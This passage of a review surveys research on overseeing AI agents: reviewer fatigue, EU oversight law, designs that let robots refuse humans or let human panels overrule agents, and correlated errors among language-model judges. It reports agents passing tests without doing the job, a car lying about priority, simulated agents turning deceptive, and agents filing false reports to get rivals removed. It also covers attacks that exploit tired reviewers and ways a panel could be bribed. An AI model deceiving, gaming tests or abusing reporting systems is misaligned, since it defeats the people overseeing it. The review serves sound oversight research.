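Permission requests cover only a small part of how developers oversee coding agents. The 17 developers in the study found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A test can only catch the failures that its author thought of, and agents sometimes produce code that passes the tests without doing its job. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft,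 as did the researchers, and all were experienced users at companies with ample resources. With this sample, the study can show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight wears down the people who do it. In the first stage, which they call "approval fatigue", people who must repeatedly approve requests stop paying attention to them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this worse. Over months, reviewers who no longer do the work themselves also lose the skill they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983, noting that the better a machine works, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies often train their models on human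 feedback, so careless approvals may reinforce mistakes in the next model.

Their position paper draws together other people's research, much of it on older kinds of automation. The evidence for automation bias is strong, but researchers have had little time to test the claim that coding agents erode their overseers' skills over the years.

### A model in which more review is less safe

Asking a person to review more actions might let more dangerous ones through if the reviewer's attention runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system sent every action above a chosen threshold to a simulated reviewer, so a lower threshold meant more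 reviews.

The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests. After that, the chance of judging request number n correctly is

1 − 0.02 × (n − C)

but never less than 0.2. With C at 25, the reviewer is right 60% of the time by the 45th request and only 20% of the time from the 65th onwards. Dangerous actions can therefore get through in two ways: the system never asks about them, or it asks a reviewer who is too tired to notice.

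| Requests before fatigue (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the system sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sends only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. Its chance of success then rises, reaching roughly 80% at about 250 harmless actions, the same maximum as in the 88% case.

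The study uses real language model outputs for its risk scores but assumes how the reviewer tires. Turan says so and calls for a study with human reviewers. If reliability falls steeply enough with every request, reviewing everything is almost automatically worse than reviewing some things. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a real one can take a break or hand over to a colleague. On the other hand, real people make mistakes even when fresh, which the simulation leaves out. The results don't justify removing human review, since even the safest setting sends about two-thirds of these difficult actions to a person.

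In the same study, three language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer agreed only moderately on which actions were risky (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one rated 45 safe. These opinions are simulated, so they don't show how much human developers would disagree. But if developers differ as much, some of what looks like careless approval is a difference in how much risk they accept.

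### What the law asks for

European law relies on human review in two main places. The first is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision, such as a loan refusal, that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

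A company could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a clerk who approves everything. European data protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start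 in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

Neither article would have helped much in San Francisco, even if European law applied there. Crossing a junction isn't the kind of decision Article 22 covers, and the AI Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate legislation. An ordinary coding agent doesn't count as high-risk under the Act. But the articles show how much legislators expect from human reviewers, and Ben Green attacks that expectation.

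In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green surveys 41 such policies. He objects that people can't do what the policies require, and that the policies therefore give false assurance. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm without evidence that it works, because a human will check it, and then blame that human when it fails. Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency must first justify using the algorithm at all, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

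The second objection is stronger, and it holds even where reviewers do some good. A reviewer who catches half of all errors isn't worth having if the organisation releases a system with three times as many errors because the reviewer is there. The objection applies less to Article 14 than to Article 22, because Article 14 mostly requires that people be *able* to step in, which a working stop button partly satisfies, and doesn't generally require them to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where in most uses two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which doubles the reviewers' workload.

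### Ways to ask people less, or better

One reply to Green is that reviewers could check a random sample of decisions instead of all of them. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. A reviewer who recognises only 70% of errors still has an 88% chance of spotting one. Sampling is especially good at detecting correlated errors, because they tend to recur across the whole fleet. It doesn't help people affected by a bad decision outside the sample, or by one in the sample that has already taken effect.

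Designers can also reserve review for the riskiest decisions. In the queue example, a rule that removes one request in four cuts the rate from 150 to about 112 a minute, which sixty reviewers can handle. Waymo's blackout marking works this way. The weakness is that something has to sort the risky cases from the rest. In Turan's study, the system could catch every dangerous action only by also stopping nearly all the safe ones, although the actions were unusually hard to judge. And if all the cars misjudge dark junctions in the same way, a rule that stops them from asking removes the human check on errors the fleet can't correct by itself.

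With a right of appeal, a human reviews a decision only after somebody complains. Far fewer cases need review, and the person who complains can supply facts that the system never had. This works for a refused loan if the applicant learns about the decision and has the time and confidence to contest it, but an appeal comes too late for a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a robotaxi.

Finally, organisations can make each review better. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers before they tire, training them to recognise fatigue, letting them keep practising the underlying work, and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. They also cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own, so a reviewer could judge first and compare afterwards. All this takes time. If a proper check needs a minute instead of 30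 seconds, the sixty reviewers can clear only 60 requests a minute and would fall behind on an ordinary day. Designers therefore need a safe way to reduce the number of requests before they can make each review longer.

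## Designs that let agents refuse humans, and designs that let a panel overrule agents

A human who reaches the agents in time may still be wrong or dishonest, and a designer has to decide in advance what the agents should do then. One proposed design lets each agent judge a human's request and refuse it. Others give a panel the power to stop the agents' work even when all the agents agree. Another proposal has no final authority and divides control so that several agents could each have prevented any harm. None of these proposals includes a test on real people, so most of the evidence concerns whether the designs are internally consistent.

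### Robots that can refuse a request

Caesar is a framework by Frasheri and colleagues for ethical decisions in groups of agents and humans. They named it after Julius Caesar because a group of senators killed him, which makes it hard to say who was responsible. Each agent has three layers, and each layer checks incoming requests.

Their main example is a care home where doctors, nurses and robots share the work, and where medicine can run short while no doctor is available. Suppose the home has ten doses of a drug for fourteen patients, and a nurse asks a robot to halve each patient's dose.

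| Layer | What it contains | What it checks | The nurse's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's norms, role and rank, and the part that makes the final decision | Does the request fit the norms? | Passes, because half a dose is within the drug's permitted limits |
| 2 | Settings for safety, security and privacy | Does the request respect the settings, and may this sender make it? | Fails, because only doctors may change a prescription |
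| 3 | Trust in other agents and humans | How reliable is the sender, given rank, past dealings and the other checks? | Passes, because the nurse has a good record |

A request for ten times the normal dose would fail at layer 1, whoever made it. A request that fails at layer 2 can still be approved, because layer 1 then weighs the breach against the harm of doing nothing. Frasheri and colleagues give the example of an intern who asks to perform a procedure reserved for a senior doctor when the patient would otherwise certainly die.

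If the robot still rejects the nurse's request, its next step depends on whether its designer gave it adjustable or fixed autonomy. A robot with adjustable autonomy can give itself a larger role and try to solve the problem, while one with fixed autonomy halts the process until an eligible supervisor arrives. In this case the supervisor has to be a doctor, and the problem arose partly because there is no doctor, so the ten doses stay in the cupboard. Halting is the cautious choice only when waiting does little harm, and Frasheri and colleagues acknowledge that if the staff and robots can't agree, no patient gets the medicine. They leave open which patients should come first.

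The same checks apply when a human wants to change how a robot works. An operator cannot edit the layer 2 settings directly but has to send a request, which the robot refuses if it conflicts with the norms. A robot with adjustable autonomy may also detach from its operator and become a peer instead of a proxy. It could even steer the group's negotiation against a superior it judges unethical.

A robot that corrects humans faces the same trade-off as the engineer who overrides the lift robots. If nurses' requests are nearly always right, even a robot that catches most of the bad ones may refuse more good requests than bad ones. Refusing those good requests may be justified to prevent overdoses, but less so to prevent a patient's medicine from arriving an hour early.

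When a robot can refuse humans, whoever wrote its norms makes the final decision. The robot's vendor chooses the default settings, and the home's administrator adjusts them before the robot starts work. Operators can later request changes to the robot's role and layer 2 settings, but their interface doesn't cover the norms. So when the robot refuses a nurse's request, it is applying a rule that somebody wrote months earlier without knowing the patient.

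Caesar makes such disputes easier to investigate, because each layer can log its result. If a robot let a stranger into a restricted room, the log could show that somebody had first persuaded it to lower its security settings, but investigators would still have to find out how.

### What one lying car did to the others

Frasheri and colleagues also simulated five self-driving cars on a map with one set of traffic lights. Near the junction, each car broadcasts whether it has priority, as an ambulance does, and the lights turn green for any car that claims it. The researchers simulated each of four scenarios 800 times, with and without a car that really had priority, and with and without a car that falsely claimed it.

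The lying car reached its destination sooner on average, and all the others took longer, including any real priority car. This is expected, because the lights treat a false claim exactly like a true one.

The simulated cars had simple norms and ranks but could not calculate trust, which is the part of Caesar that should detect lying, so the experiment shows the problem but does not test the solution. It also involves no human orders or refusals, so it is evidence about deception within a group, not about override. The researchers suggest that cars could remember one another's claims and eventually notice a contradiction, which might expose a car that lies every day on the same route but not one that lies once.

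### A human panel above an economy of agents

One organisation is responsible for all the robots in the care home, whereas agents on the open internet belong to many owners, none of whom can inspect or control the others' agents. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a working paper which has not been peer reviewed, Ruan (2026) argues that the danger lies in letting the same agents plan a task, carry it out and judge the result. Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises, although nothing had explicitly rewarded deception.

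The remedy is to divide authority as a state does. A legislative branch sets the terms of a task, an executive branch carries it out within those terms, and an adjudication branch verifies the output before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. Difficult cases go to a "Judicial DAO" (decentralised autonomous organisation), a body whose members vote under rules written into software. Because every result must be adjudicated first, the agents can't put a decision into effect merely by agreeing on it.

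Ruan calls the resulting society human-governed, but a DAO does not guarantee that its voters are people. The design also turns rulings into general rules, so a ruling on one violation changes the rules for every agent in the economy. The protection from a good ruling, or the damage from a bad one, would therefore reach all of them. Ruan traces a hypothetical cross-border settlement through the system but measures nothing, and concedes that the design needs more theory on when participants would accept a DAO's decisions as legitimate.

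*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) develops the idea into a more specific design. Agents set the terms of their joint work by ranking proposals, and a vote counts only if at least 60% of them take part. The result becomes a smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single participant can alter. Humans write the constitution, and agents cannot change it.

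An Override Panel can freeze and unfreeze the agents' operations, amend the constitution and order sanctions. Sanctions fall on an agent's human owner, who must deposit money before the agent may join and can lose that deposit. The panel cannot write task contracts or carry them out, so it can halt the agents and change their rules but cannot substitute its own decision for theirs. Ruan and Zhang also state that outsiders cannot override contracts the agents have put into force. This claim can only mean that nobody can rewrite the terms, since a human adjudicator can abort a whole mission.

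The panel's members are humans. In the published contract code, only a "human adjudicator" can call the functions that ban an agent or dismiss one of the system's own management agents. Monitoring software can freeze an agent or take part of its deposit without approval, but only a human can approve lifting a freeze. However, a contract can check only that an instruction comes from an authorised address, so the blockchain would show no difference if a panel member gave the key to a program.

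A case can reach the panel when the software freezes an agent for departing from its usual behaviour, when a statistical test finds agents voting suspiciously alike, or when a person notices something in the logs. Every agent must commit to a tamper-evident record of its work before anyone evaluates that work. The panel receives this evidence but doesn't run the logging system, which makes it harder for members to alter the record. The contracts also log who banned an agent or aborted a mission, and the reason they gave.

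In Ruan and Zhang's example, a mission uses 50 small programs that each depend on three others, which makes 150 connections for an auditor to review. At five minutes per connection, that takes 12.5 hours. Four such missions need 50 hours of auditing but may all finish within two hours, so it would take 25 auditors to keep up. Public contracts let auditors see connections to other companies' programs, which they otherwise couldn't, but don't shorten the work or reveal what happens inside each program.

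Adjudicators would also have limited expertise, with a computer science degree and ten hours of training. Ruan and Zhang estimate that such a reviewer would find a backdoor hidden in a contract's logic 30–50% of the time, and they recommend adding a professional auditor for high-risk missions. The percentages are guesses, but few others have tried to estimate r, the share of errors an overrider corrects.

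A halt can also come too late. The blockchain lags behind the agents' work by a quarter of a second to about six seconds, and during that gap an attacker who controls the machines doing the work could suppress the local stop signal.

### Who checks the panel

Ruan and Zhang limit the panel's members in several ways:

- at least five must take part, and preferably seven;
- nobody may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row;
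- nobody may judge a case that involves an agent they are associated with;
- a two-thirds majority can take away the deposit of a member who abuses the position.

The rule on sole approvers implies that one person can sometimes approve a decision alone, which is hard to reconcile with a quorum of five. The designers chose a minimum of five so that three honest members could outvote two dishonest ones. But penalties need a two-thirds vote, which is four members on a panel of five, so the three honest members cannot punish the other two if the whole panel votes. A panel of seven with two dishonest members would have the five honest votes it needs.

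The deposits are meant to make bribery too expensive. Each member deposits an equal share of the mission's value, and a briber has to compensate two-thirds of the panel for what they might lose. That costs 80% of the mission's value with five members and 71% with seven. Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribery would be irrational, but a briber who could capture the full value would still make a profit. Members who saw only a 50% chance of getting caught might accept half their deposit, which would cut the price for a panel of seven to 36%.

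The test for agents that vote alike has a similar weakness, because it assumes that agents normally rank proposals independently. With 20 proposals, two agents will almost never submit the same ranking by chance. With five proposals there are only 120 possible rankings, so among 100 agents that rank at random, about 41 of the 4,950 pairs would match. Agents that run on the same language model would probably match far more often without colluding. The panel would then have to distinguish collusion from correlated errors. Ruan and Zhang concede that the test may never detect agents that coordinate only on important votes.

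They also acknowledge that a wealthy owner willing to lose deposits can keep misbehaving until someone notices. The panel can then freeze all of that owner's agents. If the panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile, nothing in the design stops them.

Ruan and Zhang have reported results only from a pilot with five agents, which showed that the set-up was workable. Their planned main experiment will put 200 agents through 200 rounds of shared work under four levels of governance, from none to the full system, with ten runs of each. About 15% of the agents will be adversarial from the start. At round 100, the researchers will add 15 more, five of which will vote as a bloc. They will also remove 20 agents with good reputations and declare one finished project a failure. They predict that the system will detect at least 80% of such blocs, and that the panel will act within two rounds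 of an alert and at least halve a bloc's influence.

A program with fixed decision rules acts as the panel, so the experiment can test whether the panel's powers are sufficient when used promptly and consistently, but not whether people would use them that way.

### Sharing out the power to prevent harm

In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) examine how a designer can make decisions safer by the way they are divided among agents. They call an agent responsible for a harm if, at some point beforehand, the agent could have prevented it regardless of what the others did. A decision process has peer k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome.

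Their example has six factories around three lakes. The factories act one after another, and each must dump one load of pollutant into one of two lakes. Factories 1 and 4 choose between lakes A and B, factories 2 and 5 between B and C, and factories 3 and 6 between C and A. If a lake receives four loads, its fish die.

Suppose one agent decides for factories 1 to 3 and another for factories 4 to 6. If the first agent sends one load to each lake, no lake gets more than three loads, because only two of the second agent's factories can reach any one lake. The second agent can protect the fish in the same way. If fish die, each agent could have prevented it alone, so the process has two-oversight. With one agent in charge of all six factories, it would have only one-oversight.

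Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions gives k-oversight, k agents are enough to provide it. They also give an efficient procedure that finds such a division or shows that none exists. The procedure assigns a safety level to every point in the process. The level is 0 where harm has become certain. Everywhere else, it is the highest number such that no single move lowers the level by more than one and at least one available move doesn't lower it. Roughly, the level is the number of avoidable mistakes the group can make before harm becomes certain.

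The designer can divide control to get k-oversight exactly when every starting point has a level of at least k. The designer can then give one agent all the decisions at level 1, another all those at level 2, and so on up to k. Any one of these agents can prevent the harm by always avoiding moves that lower the level.

Adding agents therefore can't make a fragile process safe. In a smaller version with three factories, where two loads in the same lake kill the fish, no way of dividing control achieves more than one-oversight.

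The theorems also assume that agents act in turn and know what has happened so far. When agents vote simultaneously, there may be no single agent who could have prevented the harm. If three agents all vote for a harmful option, none of them could have stopped it alone by voting differently. The same applies to a seven-person panel that decides by majority. Giving each member a veto would make all seven responsible for any harmful approval, but one stubborn or dishonest member could then block any approval.

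Doing nothing can also be harmful. If two agents must both approve a dose of medicine, either can prevent an overdose. But if the patient will die without the dose, one wrongful refusal is enough to kill. If either agent can give the dose alone, a single refusal no longer blocks it, but a single agent's mistake can cause an overdose. The designer has to decide which mistake is worse before dividing control between the agents.

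Mohsen and Naumov recommend two-oversight as a defence against one rogue agent, and (k + 1)-oversight against k agents that collude. This works if the remaining agent uses its power well. But safety depends on how many agents judge independently, rather than on the total number used in the theorems, because two agents that run on the same model may miss the same dangers.

### A bad order and a bad consensus

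To compare the designs, suppose a dishonest manager at the care home orders the robots to hand over medicine so he can resell it. On another day, the robots all use the same faulty table and agree to give patients twice the safe dose, and a nurse notices.

| Design | The manager's order | The robots' double dose |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar | The robots refuse if their norms forbid theft or he lacks clearance | The robots check the nurse's correction against the same faulty table and may refuse it |
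| Ruan's three branches | Adjudicators can block the handover, unless they work for the manager | Adjudicators can block the dose, if they don't rely on the same table |
| AgentCity | The panel can freeze the robots and fine their owner | The panel can freeze the robots, but may need five members to agree, and correct doses stop too |
| Peer k-oversight | Any robot with control over the handover can prevent it | One robot with a correct table could prevent it, but here there is none |

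Caesar protects best against the dishonest manager, because each robot can refuse at once without calling anybody. It would protect less against a doctor who made an honest mistake within the permitted limits, because the doctor's order would pass all three checks. It is weakest against the faulty table, where the only person who is right has to persuade machines that share the error.

AgentCity's panel can act against a unanimous group, but somebody has to alert it. The monitoring software compares each agent with its own past behaviour, so a robot that has used the faulty table since its first day would look normal. The nurse's report would probably be the only warning, and patients would keep getting double doses until the panel acted.

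A designer could combine the strengths of Caesar and a human override by letting robots refuse orders to act but not orders to stop. A robot could refuse to hand over medicine but would have to obey anyone on the staff who told it to stop giving a dose. Frasheri and colleagues instead put every request through the same checks. Under the combined design, the nurse could stop the double doses immediately, and the manager could not make the robots steal for him. He could still hurt patients by ordering the robots to stop giving needed medicine. To limit that, the designer could make a stop order expire after a short time unless a second person confirms it.

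## Language-model agents that judge one another, and reviewers that can overrule them

Human reviewers are slow and scarce, so some designers let language models check other language models. The agents in a group can report members that break the rules, or a separate reviewer can replace a decision before it takes effect. The designer decides in advance how much power a report or review has and doesn't need to look at individual cases. These checks depend on the checking model making different mistakes from the model it checks, and researchers have measured how often that happens.

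### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers from more than 350 models. On one public test with four possible answers per question, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Models that picked wrong answers at random would have agreed a third of the time. On another test, where most questions had ten options, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A designer who buys agents from several companies therefore gets less variety than the different brands suggest.

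Models can share wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict just because those answers are tempting, as they would be to people who had never met. Shared mistakes affect a vote in the same way whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so on about one question in seven, a correct answer from at least one model lost the vote.

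A formula from survey statistics converts shared errors into a number of independent voters. If ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors (0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err together), then n voters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so extra voters soon add almost nothing. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a correlation of 0.1, at which a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters.

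Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to models that judge which of two responses is better. These are their results for one set of 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of a member | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models from Google | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
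| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The strongest three models come from three different companies but still share the most errors. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more varied but its majority slightly less accurate. On 300 other pairs, which concerned safety, the panel of eleven scored 71.3% and the strongest three scored 68.0%. The number of independent judges is therefore useful for judging how much a unanimous vote proves, but not for predicting accuracy.

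The correlation also limits how well one model can review another, because a useful reviewer has to be accurate and make different errors from the model it reviews. If two models are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, one will catch only about 40% of the other's mistakes, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. A small open model is a more independent reviewer, because its errors have a correlation of only about 0.07 with those of the strong models. But it is right only 66% of the time, and if it could always impose its own choice, the whole system would also be right only 66% of the time.

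In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. However, a designer can identify the best model only by testing the models against known answers. The average model was right on about 67.5% of the items, so a designer without those answers would still do better to poll all nine than to pick one at random.

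Giving voting models different information may help more than using models from different developers. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that sort speakers at council meetings. All three run on the same language model but receive different supporting material. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier. This is one case, and nobody knows how far it generalises.

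### Agents that report one another

A group whose members supervise one another also has to cope with dishonest members. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built three simulated environments to study competing agents that could report one another for breaking rules. The platform could remove an accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run.

| | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
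|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16, 32 or 64 | 16, 32 or 64 | 4 to 20 |
| Task in each round | Write a post to promote a product | Answer the same request as a rival | Take up to 100 fish from a shared lake |
| Reward | Votes from 64 simulated users | A point for winning the votes of five simulated users | The number of fish caught |
| Source of the rules | Meta's advertising standards | OpenAI's usage policies | The UN food agency's fishing code |

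The lake starts with 3,000 fish and partly restocks itself each round, but if fewer than 100 fish remain, fishing ends for everyone.

Half the agents in each group were good and half were bad. In the main experiments, all ran on versions of the language model Qwen3-Next-80B. The researchers produced one kind of bad agent by training the model further on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the three environments. They gave the matching good agents the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. They gave the other bad agents written instructions instead. In one version, they told the agents to win at all costs. In another, they added a hint that the agents could use the reporting system to eliminate competitors, and in the most explicit version they told the agents to do so.

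The researchers tested four kinds of bad agent in each of three environments, making 12 settings. They ran each setting with eight random seeds, which vary the chance events in a simulation, and each run lasted up to 15 rounds. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then decided which agents had broken a rule. Its verdicts matched a stronger model's for 81% to 89% of agents.

### False reports as a weapon

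In the simplest arrangement, a single report removed an agent. The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke the rules more often than the good ones. They also filed many false reports, although their training did not involve reporting. One agent gave its motive in its written reasoning: "their product seems to be a direct competitor to mine". In the marketing and chatbot environments, the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Agents built on a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly. The number of competitors did not clearly affect the rate of false reports.

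In the fishing environment, the reports of these specially trained agents were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that overfishing harms everyone at the lake, so even a selfish agent has reason to report the real offenders. They contrast this with a marketing agent, which gains from the removal of any rival, even one that obeys the rules.

That can't be the whole explanation, because removing an honest fisher also leaves more fish for the others. Agents told to win at all costs did report indiscriminately in the same environment, and within three rounds most of the agents were gone. How agents use the power to remove others therefore depends on their training and instructions as well as what they stand to gain.

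### Five ways to respond to a report

The researchers compared five mechanisms:

- Naive removes every agent that another agent reports.
- Checked passes each report to a small language model, which removes the accused only if it finds a clear violation.
- Backfire does the same but also removes the reporter if the small model rejects the report.
- RepVote keeps a reliability score for each agent and checks an accused agent only when the reports against it carry enough weight.
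- EscRepVote works like RepVote but lowers the score more steeply with each further false report.

In RepVote, an agent's reliability is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

where v counts its reports that the small model confirmed and f those that it rejected. A newcomer starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused, and a check takes place once that total reaches 2/3. So a newcomer can trigger a check alone. After one rejected report its score drops to 1/2, and it needs another agent's support.

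An agent can get around this by mixing true reports with false ones. With two confirmed reports for every rejected one, its score stays at 2/3 indefinitely. EscRepVote therefore replaces f with 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f). One rejected report cuts a newcomer's score to 1/3, and a second cuts it to 1/6. An agent filing 300 reports can keep its score at 2/3 with 100 false ones under RepVote, but with only nine under EscRepVote.

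The best mechanism removed half as large a share of innocent agents as Naive did when both removed the same share of rule-breakers. To compare the mechanisms over a whole run, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of rule-breakers removed against the share of innocent agents removed, round by round. They then divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than chance, and higher scores are better.

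| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of the 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The first three columns of figures are for the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire did better when bad agents had explicit instructions to abuse the system, because every false report they filed exposed them. Its score for chatbots then rose to 6.83. But Backfire also removes good agents that make an honest mistake. In the marketing environment, when agents were told only to win, it had removed about the same share of rule-breakers as EscRepVote by the end, but roughly twice the share of innocent agents. A designer who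 doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

No human sees any of these cases. The researchers set each mechanism's rules and formulas beforehand, and software applies them to halt one agent at a time. Naive needs only the report. The other four also need the accused agent's public actions from the last three rounds, the rules and the reporter's stated reason. RepVote and EscRepVote also need a lasting record of each reporter, and on an open platform an agent could escape a bad record by returning under a new name. The small model does not read the agents' private reasoning, which a real platform would seldom have. The other agents learn only which agents were removed, and a removed agent cannot appeal.

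An appeal would matter most to an honest agent whose accurate report the small model rejects. Under EscRepVote, a newcomer in this position needs six confirmed reports to get back to 2/3, and until then it cannot trigger a check by itself. If most agents share a misconception with the model that checks them, the one agent that sees the problem loses its influence.

Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that an attacker could try to fool the checking model directly, which they did not test. Their proofs about the scores cover a single agent that files a fixed proportion of false reports, not groups that coordinate, although a few bad agents did send messages that threatened rivals or asked others to report them. The only penalty was permanent removal. The researchers suggest testing temporary suspensions and reduced visibility, which would harm an innocent agent less but also deter a guilty one less.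 They also propose compulsory reviews of randomly chosen agents, because agents may never report many violations voluntarily, and closer scrutiny of reports against direct rivals.

### A reviewer with broad or limited power

A designer can also leave every agent in place and let a reviewer overrule particular decisions. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tests how much power such a reviewer should have. In each task, an agent proposes one of seven options under two duties, the first of which takes priority. In one set of tasks, the options are portfolios of public projects. The first duty is to stay within a budget and reach enough people in a protected group, and the second is to choose the portfolio with the greatest total benefit among those that qualify.

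In the other set, the options are policies, and seven simulated people each have a preferred position. The first duty is to keep the policy within a set distance of one protected person's position. The second is to minimize its total distance from all seven positions. Each set has 96 tasks. For each task, Ali planted three proposals in turn: the best option, one that violated the first duty, and one that met the first duty but was not the best.

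The reviewers were two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. For each proposal, the reviewer filled in a form with the relevant figures, a verdict on whether the proposal broke the first duty, and a recommended option. Ali then applied two rules to the same form. Under broad override, any readable recommendation took effect. Under the "evidence gate", it took effect only if a program confirmed from the task data that the proposal broke the first duty and the replacement met it. Because both rules used the same reviews, any difference in the results comes from the reviewer's power, not its skill.

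When the proposal violated the first duty, the rules led to nearly the same results. The gate blocked at most two in 96 of the repairs that would have reached the best option. The results differed for proposals that already met the first duty, which the gate never changes. The table shows the effect of broad override on these proposals. Its last column gives the break-even point from the inequality in the lift example. An override helps only if the agent is right less often than that.

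| Tasks | Reviewer | Best proposals spoiled (c) | Second-rate proposals corrected (r) | Break-even, r/(r + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen | 85 of 96 | 2 of 96 | 2.3% |
| Policies | Mistral | 85 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 6.6% |
| Portfolios | Qwen | 57 of 96 | 49 of 96 | 46.2% |
| Portfolios | Mistral | 39 of 96 | 84 of 96 | 68.3% |

For the policy tasks, broad override helps only an agent that almost never finds the best option. For the portfolios, Mistral improves any agent that finds the best option in less than 68.3% of its compliant proposals. Ali's own calculation gives the same four thresholds. The same reviewer can help on one kind of task and do harm on another, so a designer needs to measure r and c for the specific task.

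The result also depends on what counts as right. When Mistral had broad power over the policy tasks, it replaced all 96 violating proposals with compliant ones and turned only three of the 192 compliant proposals into violations. If only the first duty matters, r is 100%, c is about 1.6%, and the break-even point is 98.5%. If the second duty matters too, the same reviews spoiled most of the best proposals.

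Ali also let the models make their own proposals for the policy tasks. Qwen found the best option in only eight of 96 tasks. When a second copy of Qwen reviewed these proposals with broad power, it corrected two and spoiled seven of the eight, which left three right. Mistral found the best option in four tasks, and its reviewer spoiled all four but corrected six others. The inequality predicts both outcomes, because Qwen started above its break-even point (8.3% right, against about 2.5%) and Mistral started below its own (4.2%, against about 6.1%). Mistral's review was a net gain only because so few of the original proposals were right. Under the gate, Qwen's reviewer corrected one proposal and spoiled none, and Mistral's did not change the number right.

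### Giving the reviewer permission to do nothing

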